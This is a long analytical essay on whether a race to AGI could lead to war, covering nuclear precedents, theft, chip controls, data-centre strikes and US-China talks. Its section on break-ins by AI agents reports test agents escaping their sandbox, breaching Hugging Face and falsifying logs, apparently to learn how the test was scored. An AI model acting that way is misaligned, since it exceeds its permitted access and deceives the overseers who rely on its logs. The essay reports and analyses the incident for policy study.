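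The American strikes caused no reported deaths, but the twelve-day war around them killed roughly 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting then stopped. American officials said the strikes had set the programme back by about two years, while a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months.

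On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. President Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but one of the main reasons he gave for the new war was to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Iran struck targets in several Arab countries, including commercial data centres. Estimates of the dead run from about 9,000 to over 15,000 across the region, most of them in Iran and Lebanon. The war had other causes, so we can't attribute all of these deaths to the effort to stop an Iranian bomb. Still, the limited attack of 2025 did not settle the dispute, and a far larger one followed.

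It is still unclear how much time the attacks gained. In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no repairs at the damaged sites since June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). This counts against the prediction that Iran would rebuild quickly, though a second war may have prevented rebuilding. But the agency has not been able to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It also doesn't know exactly where one declared enrichment plant near Isfahan is, or whether the plant holds nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*.

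Inspectors could visit the main sites before June 2025, but they have not returned to any of the bombed ones. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that air strikes could push a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

### How often states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that had no nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had previously been in violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests clashed.

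They found little sign that the prospect of military retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred attackers. That seems to conflict with individual cases, since fear of condemnation helped stop India from bombing Kahuta, and the expected military consequences helped stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea. Such concerns may decide a few cases without producing a general pattern. The finding also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so we can't use it to predict how an attacker would weigh a nuclear reply.

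The estimated effect of earlier conflict is large but imprecise, at 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, or a plausible range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the data and code behind Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 journal version and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the pattern would hold in new cases.

In a later study of the consequences, the same two scholars examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They counted only the attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar as peacetime attacks, and treated American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of the conflict left over from the Gulf War. They found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds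 of bombs on a Norwegian plant that supplied the German programme with heavy water, but delayed production by only a few months.

There were two peacetime raids between 1941 and 2012, or about one every 35 years, but the share of serious plans that end in an attack is more useful to a rival deciding how worried to be. Fuhrmann describes at least ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear sites but never did, including Egypt and Israel in 1967 and the Soviet Union and South Africa in the 1970s. Counting these with the two Israeli raids gives two attacks in twelve cases, or about 17 per cent. Adding the Israeli and American attacks on Iran raises this to four in fourteen, or 29 per cent, and a rate that depends so much on one target is not a firm basis for a forecast.

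The sample is also unrepresentative. Governments don't publish every plan they reject, so some pairs may be missing from the list. If ten are missing, the rate falls back to 17 per cent. A country that expects to be bombed may never start a programme, or may give it up early, so there is no attack to count. Successful covert sabotage may look like an accident.

Attackers choose easy targets, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with AI. Iraq and Syria each had one vital site and no nuclear weapons, which helps explain why Israel could destroy both reactors without a war. India called off its raid on Kahuta at the last minute, and Fuhrmann thinks war with Pakistan would have been possible and perhaps likely if Indira Gandhi had gone ahead. The attacks on record therefore stayed small partly because the more dangerous ones never happened.

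Only three pairs on the list consist of great powers: the United States and the Soviet Union, the United States and China, and the Soviet Union and China, which came close to war over their border in 1969. None of the three led to an attack. By the calculation applied to the exercises above, that is compatible with a true rate of attack as high as 63 per cent.

### When attacks delay a programme and when they hasten it

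Early attacks seem to work best. The peacetime raids that delayed a nuclear programme came well before the target was near a bomb, when the programme still had a single vital site and few skilled people. But an attack on a distant threat is also the hardest to justify to other governments, and the most likely to be based on a mistaken judgment of the threat.

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief offers a similar pattern for the long-term effect as a plausible hypothesis. After an attack, a country with only a small nuclear programme may decide that starting again is not worth it. A country that has mastered every step can rebuild faster, and its leaders have a new reason to want a deterrent. The outcome for countries in between is hard to predict. Iran is the first major test of this hypothesis. It had mastered enrichment by 2025, so the hypothesis implies that the attacks made an Iranian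 bomb more likely, but there is no public evidence yet that Iran has built one.

Governments may nevertheless have reason to wait. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which one state invests in nuclear weapons while its rival cannot see its progress clearly. Unless they reach a deal, the rival waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting makes sense because the programme might fail without a war. But the rival may learn of a breakthrough too late, as the Americans did in 1949, or attack a programme that had made little progress.

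The worst mistake of this kind was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and its allies launched largely over weapons programmes that inspectors later found had ended years before. The war killed far more people than all raids on reactors combined, but a list of air strikes on nuclear plants leaves it out.

### Mueller's lessons for AI programmes

Karl Mueller applied this history to AI in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper of July 2025. He studied earlier shifts in power between states and nuclear proliferation to learn what makes leaders choose preventive attack, and considered both a state about to lose the race and one defending a lead it has already won. He concluded that uncertainty could push leaders either way. They might feel especially strong pressure to act because a rival's AGI could turn out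 to be overwhelming, or they might be reluctant to take a great risk over a danger whose size and timing nobody knows. He expects the tense years to be those just before and just after AGI arrives.

Mueller lists four things that AGI's advocates expect it to give a state: irresistible military and cyber power, defences that make it invulnerable, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate other countries' politics. A first atomic bomb offered little beyond military power. A state falling behind in AI can therefore imagine more ways of being defeated than Kennedy could when he considered China's bomb. But Hiroshima had already shown what a bomb could do, while no government has seen any of the four benefits on the scale Mueller describes.

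In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Mueller argues that an AI race would cause more wars only if it gave leaders a new motive to use force and deterrence then failed. He notes that deterrence usually succeeds, and that wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years despite plentiful hostility. His example of deterrence failing is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation because the alternative looked worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling a similar desperation if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

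This makes the nuclear record somewhat less reassuring. Most governments that called off attacks on nuclear sites could expect to survive a rival's bomb because they had or could hope to get a deterrent or a protector. A government that saw no such way to live with a rival's AGI would be closer to Japan's position.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Private companies own the leading American AI projects, and their data centres also serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers. Attacking these data centres would harm more bystanders than bombing an isolated reactor and would be harder to present as self-defence. Past cases suggest this makes open force only slightly less likely. Israel bombed Osirak although it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed a power station at Bushehr that a West German company was building for Iran.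 Commercial ownership also makes theft easier, because a company that wants to hire quickly and sell widely can't guard itself as the Manhattan Project did.

Soviet spies could steal the design of an atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the finished product. This makes theft more attractive to states, and it gives a state that is behind in AI, but has enough chips to run a stolen model, an alternative to war.

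The ease of copying a model also makes bombing less attractive. Iran's missing uranium is already hard to trace, and a copy of a model would be harder because it can leave the country in seconds. An attacker could still bomb data centres and chip factories, but it would need to hit many of them, and the nuclear record suggests that programmes with many sites survive.

Reactors and enrichment plants are large and specialised, and inspectors can sometimes visit them, but American intelligence still misjudged the Soviet nuclear programme in 1949 and Iraq's in 2003. If AI progress is even harder to observe, as Arnold argued, Bas and Coe's model implies more surprises and more mistaken attacks. It is unclear whether there would be more attacks in total, because doubt could make a cautious government wait and a frightened one strike early.

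AI might shift the balance of power faster than the atomic bomb did, and of the possible differences between the two, this one should worry us most. When the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, the United States had well over 100 and kept a large numerical lead for more than a decade. It had time to adjust, and so had less reason to strike. If AI produced a comparable shift in months, the temptation to attack would be much stronger. Mueller doubts that the shift would be so fast, since he expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s and thinks that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

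**Nuclear weapons.** Every successful strike on a nuclear programme has hit a country that could not reply with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both can. The comparison therefore makes an open attack between them look more likely than it is, probably by a wide margin, because China could do far more damage to the United States in reply than Iraq or Syria could have done to Israel.

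Nuclear weapons do not fully protect a country from attack. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, although Israel was believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Israel did not retaliate. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there, an operation Fearon mentions in his chapter of the same collection. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Both attackers were already at war and had less to lose than the United States or China would in peacetime. For those two countries, spying like Fuchs's and sabotage like Stuxnet have more precedent than an air raid, and nuclear weapons do less to deter them.

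## What states and companies have done so far to take, control or stop AI

So far, states and companies have fought over AI mostly by stealing secrets, restricting access to chips and disputing who decides what a model may do. Iran bombed commercial data centres in 2026, but there is no public evidence that any government has used force to stop a rival from developing AI.

### Stolen secrets and copied answers

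The clearest proven theft was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took more than 1,000 files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI between May 2022 and April 2023. He pasted text from company files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding was setting up his own AI company in China and had applied to a government talent programme there, but the case didn't show that Chinese intelligence had sent him.

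In early 2023, a hacker read an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of the company's technology, according to the New York Times, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI's executives thought a private individual was responsible and did not tell the FBI. Governments therefore depend partly on companies' reports to learn whether foreign states are stealing AI secrets.

Neither thief got any weights. Apart from the leak of Meta's model in 2023, the best-known loss of weights came in January 2024, when an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. There is no public proof that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, but a competent spy agency would try to leave no evidence.

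A rival can also acquire part of a model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, so no single account had to look suspicious. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

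Outsiders can't check these figures, and the accusation helped Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls, which it was making at the time. Distillation clearly breaks a company's terms of service, but it's less clear whether it breaks the law. The White House sided with the companies in April 2026 and accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on an industrial scale, a charge China rejected.

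If distillation works as well as the American companies fear, a country that is behind can stay fairly close without spies, and it has less reason to sabotage the leader. But distillation works only on models that the owner sells to the public. A company whose AI had begun to automate research could keep its best model to itself, and its rivals would have to either steal the weights or fall behind.

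Suspicion of espionage can disrupt business and politics even when nobody has proved a theft. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, in November 2026. The New York Times had reported his relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation a smear. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the allegations did not come up.

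### How well laboratories can protect weights

AI companies' accounts of their own security fit the middling ratings mentioned earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 measures, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. The measures were meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. Anthropic said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who targeted the company specifically, and these are the thieves who matter most in a contest between great powers.

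One of the measures is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights, which are so large that a slow connection would greatly delay a theft. Suppose that the weights fill one terabyte. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at a megabit per second, which would give the security staff more time to notice. The limit does nothing against someone who walks out with a hard drive or who has taken over the software that enforces it. It also does little to protect algorithms, since a valuable idea can fit in a short message, and Ding's notes would have passed through in minutes.

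Companies that sell access to a model have to keep copies of it in many data centres, some of them abroad, and each copy is another target. Strictly isolating the model would drive away customers and slow down research. A company with competitors has little reason to accept these drawbacks alone, so protecting models against a determined state will probably require government money or orders.

### Chip controls and smuggling

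Chips are harder to steal than weights, since a thief has to carry them across a border. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The policy has changed direction several times since. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing power, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

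The decision to sell China better chips for a commission suggests that the American administration's actions don't yet match its rhetoric about winning. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power within a few years would be unlikely to sell its main rival better chips. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. That is a sensible aim in a long commercial rivalry, but it would matter much less in a short race to AGI.

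Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few because they were trying to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Trump has suggested that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

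Chinese companies could still use data centres in third countries to rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a new rule. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

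Smugglers have brought some AI chips into China despite the export controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men over the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the group set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

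The dummy servers are a bad sign for any treaty that relies on tracking chips, because an inspector who counts boxes in a warehouse can miss a large diversion. But smuggled chips arrive in scattered batches, often without technical support, and are harder to assemble into one huge training cluster. Export controls probably slow a Chinese project without coming close to stopping it.

China has responded with economic pressure of its own. It threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, whose industry needs these minerals, was about to expire. So far, China has used its control over minerals and kept negotiating while the United States tries to hold back Chinese AI. This is weak evidence about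 a real race to AGI, because Chinese leaders may not believe that the chips decide their country's survival.

### Governments against their own companies

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its model Claude was the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not set limits on the armed forces beyond those in the law.

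On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. He also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger. He refused the demand. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

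Losing the contract hurt Anthropic very little, because its full value was only 1.4 per cent of the company's annual revenue, then about $14 billion. The designation was far more dangerous because it could have forced defence contractors to drop Claude as well. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, under another law, before hearing the arguments.

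The American government stopped far short of the forcible confiscation that Paul Christiano expected an economically dominant AI firm to face. It did not take Anthropic's weights or staff, and it did not use the Defense Production Act. But it could also buy models that were about as good from OpenAI and others. If one company had the only AGI, the Pentagon could not replace it with a competitor, and officials would have a much stronger reason to take control. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how governments treat an AI company with close competitors than of how they would treat a monopolist.

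It also showed that the military values current AI enough to fight over the terms of its use. American newspapers reported that Claude helped with planning in the war against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. Agencies had six months to replace Claude and evidently could not do so immediately.

China's government has tended to exert control earlier and with less publicity. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. Meta had bought it for about $2 billion. A Chinese founder has little prospect of getting a court to block a government order while contesting it, as a company can in the United States.

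### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company. Amazon said that drones had directly hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to put out fires caused more damage. Amazon expected a long recovery.

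Amazon divides each of its regions into groups of data centres, called availability zones, with separate power supplies. The Emirates region has three zones, and most services can survive the loss of one, but the strikes impaired two. Computing, storage and database services failed or slowed, and banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing app Careem had outages. Amazon told customers to back up their data and move their work to other parts of the world. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March.

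Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to find out what role such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Tasnim, another Iranian agency, then published a list of offices and data centres belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American technology companies, and presented them as legitimate targets.

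Iran aimed to harm its enemies' infrastructure, not to halt AI development. Amazon's sites in the Gulf are general-purpose data centres that serve banks and shops, and nothing suggests that anyone was training a frontier model there. Iran said nothing about AGI, and destroying these buildings would have barely affected American AI research. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* claims that the strikes knocked American military systems offline, but it gives no source, and Amazon reported only damage to its own services.

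In early April, an Iranian military spokesman said Iran would destroy Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian power stations. The target was an AI facility, but it mattered here as an expensive American asset that Iran could threaten, much like an oil terminal.

The attacks showed that a country with no prospect of building a frontier model can use drones to damage the data centres of one of the world's richest companies. Amazon had spread its machines across several sites to protect against fires and power cuts, but this did not help enough against an enemy who could attack two zones in one night. Customers who kept copies of their work in another region could carry on, which supports the view that an attacker who wants to stop an AI project must destroy many sites. The strikes took place in a war that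 had already begun, so they can't show how the United States would respond to an attack on a data centre in peacetime.

### A plan for stopping a Chinese AGI, and the reply from Beijing

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama White House official, examined the question directly in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). He assumes that AGI is near or already exists, without forecasting whether it will come, and works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived.

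Stokes's options for stopping a Chinese AGI become increasingly dangerous, starting with diplomacy and espionage. Sabotage comes next, either by people who get inside the facility or by cyberattacks, which Stokes thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs are "the final option", which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation. He includes preventive strikes before China has finished the system. American agencies would have to decide which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk that the attack would start a general war.

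Stokes doesn't recommend carrying out any of these attacks now. He recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. He argues that China's own record of taking American technology would justify the theft. Preparing for it would take time, because American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technology for decades. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China about AI and a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards AGI. Press coverage left most of this out, and TechRadar even said that the report treats AGI as inevitable.

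The report also gives a reason to doubt that the plan will be needed. Stokes concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI industry as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. The American government could therefore end up preparing to bomb Chinese data centres over a project that China isn't pursuing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future.

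Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's main daily, responded with an angry editorial. It called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that Stokes's ideas could enter official policy when people like him returned to government. Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS, later ran Asia policy at the White House, so the concern has some basis. The editorial's better argument is that if any country may label another's supercomputers, power grids or chip plants a strategic threat and attack them, no country's facilities are safe, including America's.

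Neither text is government policy. CNAS advises officials but has no authority over them, and no American official has publicly adopted Stokes's options. Global Times often takes a harsher tone than Chinese diplomats do. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that about three weeks after the editorial, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking with the United States about AI. Even so, Chinese planners can now read a former White House official's account of how their data centres might be bombed. Some will take it as a hint of what the Pentagon is preparing, and they may prepare a response before they have better evidence.

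### Break-ins by AI agents

An AI company can break into another country's computers without meaning to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs that would have revealed what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and judged that it seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

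Nobody at Hugging Face could have guessed that purpose from the intrusion itself. A victim's analysts would see hundreds of intruders working together and covering their tracks, which until recently only a state or a very large criminal group could have organised. If the victim were a Chinese ministry and the traffic came from servers rented by a company with Pentagon contracts, the analysts could reasonably conclude that the American government had ordered the attack. American officials would be telling the truth if they denied ordering it, even though the attack was real.

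In an invented example, the Chinese analysts think the intrusion is 80 per cent likely to be a state attack. A denial would not change their estimate, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both issue it. A warning before they found the intrusion would be much better evidence of an accident, because a government would rarely expose its own secret operation. If American officials gave such warnings after half of all accidents, and as a cover story for 2 per cent of real attacks, a warning would reduce the probability of a state attack from 80 to about 14 per cent.

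OpenAI could not have given a warning in time, because it found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. The week of uncertainty did no great harm between two friendly companies, but the same delay would be much more dangerous if agents entered a power grid or a military network while two governments were already close to war.

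These accidents also give states an excuse for deliberate cyberattacks. A government could now blame a runaway test and find a company willing to confirm the story. Victims will learn to distrust that explanation, which will make real accidents harder to clear up. Most intrusions will still not lead to fighting, because states have tolerated a lot of hacking by each other for decades.

### The US-China dialogue

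The United States and China have begun to set up a way to warn each other of AI incidents. Their officials held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and in September officials included it in the two countries' trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, Arab48 reported in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

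On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term doesn't mean that the governments have agreed on anything about systems far better than humans.

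Two months later, the channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The September statements said the two countries had agreed to establish the channel, but by the Shenzhen summit in November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism.

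Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, thinks the United States and China would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely trigger for an alert. That would cover a case like Hugging Face, if the company knew what its agents had done. Each alert would also reveal something about what the sending country's newest models can do, so officials will be tempted to report late or leave out details.

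After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new agreement would extend that idea to conventional war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit mentions the new agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

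The next round of the dialogue was due by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set it for the 27th, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on the 24th, still described it as upcoming. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed. The officials preparing it also handle trade, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a dispute over chips could easily interrupt the talks on accidents.

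## Would wars over AI be more or less destructive than present wars?

A conflict over AI could end with one wrecked computer system and no deaths, or with a nuclear war that kills tens of millions of people. Most of today's wars are small and a few are enormous, so whether a conflict over AI would be worse depends partly on which of them we compare it with.

### What wars cost now

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the usual source for conflict deaths, counts people killed directly by organised violence, but not those who die of hunger or disease because of a war. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at about 244,600, or roughly one person in 34,000 worldwide. The total for 2024 was 187,000, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, only 2022 has been deadlier than 2025,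 with about 317,000 deaths according to the writer Dror Poleg's chart of the same data.

UCDP recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths worldwide. The other seven, which included fighting between Israel and Iran and between India and Pakistan, killed far fewer.

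Earlier wars were just as uneven. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war exceeds a given death toll is proportional to that toll raised to the power of −0.53, so wars ten times as deadly are about 30 per cent as common. Thirty wars that each kill a million people cause three times as many deaths as a hundred wars that each kill 100,000, so a few huge wars account for most of the dead.

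A single year's war deaths are a poor guide to the long-run average. The two world wars killed roughly 70 to 120 million people, including civilians. Averaged over all the years since 1900, that is 550,000 to 950,000 deaths a year, or two to four times the toll in 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether large wars have become less likely. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from a lull due to chance. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) included smaller wars in their analysis and found that wars probably became less deadly from about 1950. Neither result rules out a war larger than any so far, and nuclear weapons have made such a war possible.

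To see what AI adds to a war's destructiveness, we need to compare a war between the United States and China over AI with a war between them over something else, most likely Taiwan. Comparing it with the average present war would be misleading. A long war between the two countries would probably kill more people than most conflicts on UCDP's list, whatever it was about, because both have such large armed forces.

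### Taiwan and nuclear war

In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times in a war game. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually stopped the invasion, but with heavy losses. CSIS estimated that about 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops would die in three weeks. That is about 4,400 deaths a week, excluding Taiwanese and Japanese deaths, compared with about 1,800 a week in the Russia-Ukraine war in 2025.

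The game left out nuclear weapons. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added them in 15 further games, described in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024). The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese invasion was failing and defeat might threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy that offered China a way out did more to prevent their use than American nuclear threats did.

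AI gives China and the United States more reason to fight over Taiwan, whose factories make around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. It could also make the war harder to stop. A Chinese leader who thought that losing Taiwan meant permanently losing the AI race would have another reason to risk using nuclear weapons, and an American leader with the same belief would be slower to offer a way out.

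Neither side could expect to gain Taiwan's chip factories by fighting, though. The factories need foreign machines, materials and engineers, and would probably stop working even if they survived the bombing. A country that wants their chips therefore has a strong reason to keep the peace. American export controls weaken that reason for China, because the factories can't sell it their best chips and it would lose less if they were destroyed. If the United States depended on the factories for its lead in AI, a Chinese government that was falling behind might even see some benefit in their destruction.

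Estimates for nuclear war are much higher. Princeton University's *Plan A* (2019) simulated an escalating war between the United States and Russia and found that 34 million people would die in the first few hours and 57 million would be injured. Xia, Robock and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) included the famine that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, and estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a full war between the same two countries.

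Famine accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates, and its severity depends on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air for years. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found far less soot at that height than earlier work had. On every estimate, a nuclear war would be vastly more destructive than any present war, whether it was fought over AI or over Taiwan.

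### Why fighting over AI could kill more

A government that goes to war because it fears what its rival will become will find it harder to stop than one that wants land, because the rival can sign a ceasefire and then rebuild. In *How Wars End* (2009), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that states which expect the enemy to break any settlement often hold out for total victory, as the Allies did when they demanded unconditional surrender in the Second World War. AI seems especially likely to create this fear because copies of a model's weights can survive the bombing of every known data centre. An attacker might therefore feel safe only once it controlled the rival's government.

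Nobody can expect to conquer a country that still has a working nuclear arsenal, and nuclear powers have so far settled for less than conquest in their conflicts with each other. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days in May 2025, though neither faced permanent subjugation. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a government may risk nuclear war over the balance of power, but that crisis also ended in a bargain.

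AI might also supply deadlier weapons. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the experts thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Some of that progress would go into weapons. Biological weapons are the most worrying, because a disease can spread far beyond the battlefield and a small group might be able to release it.

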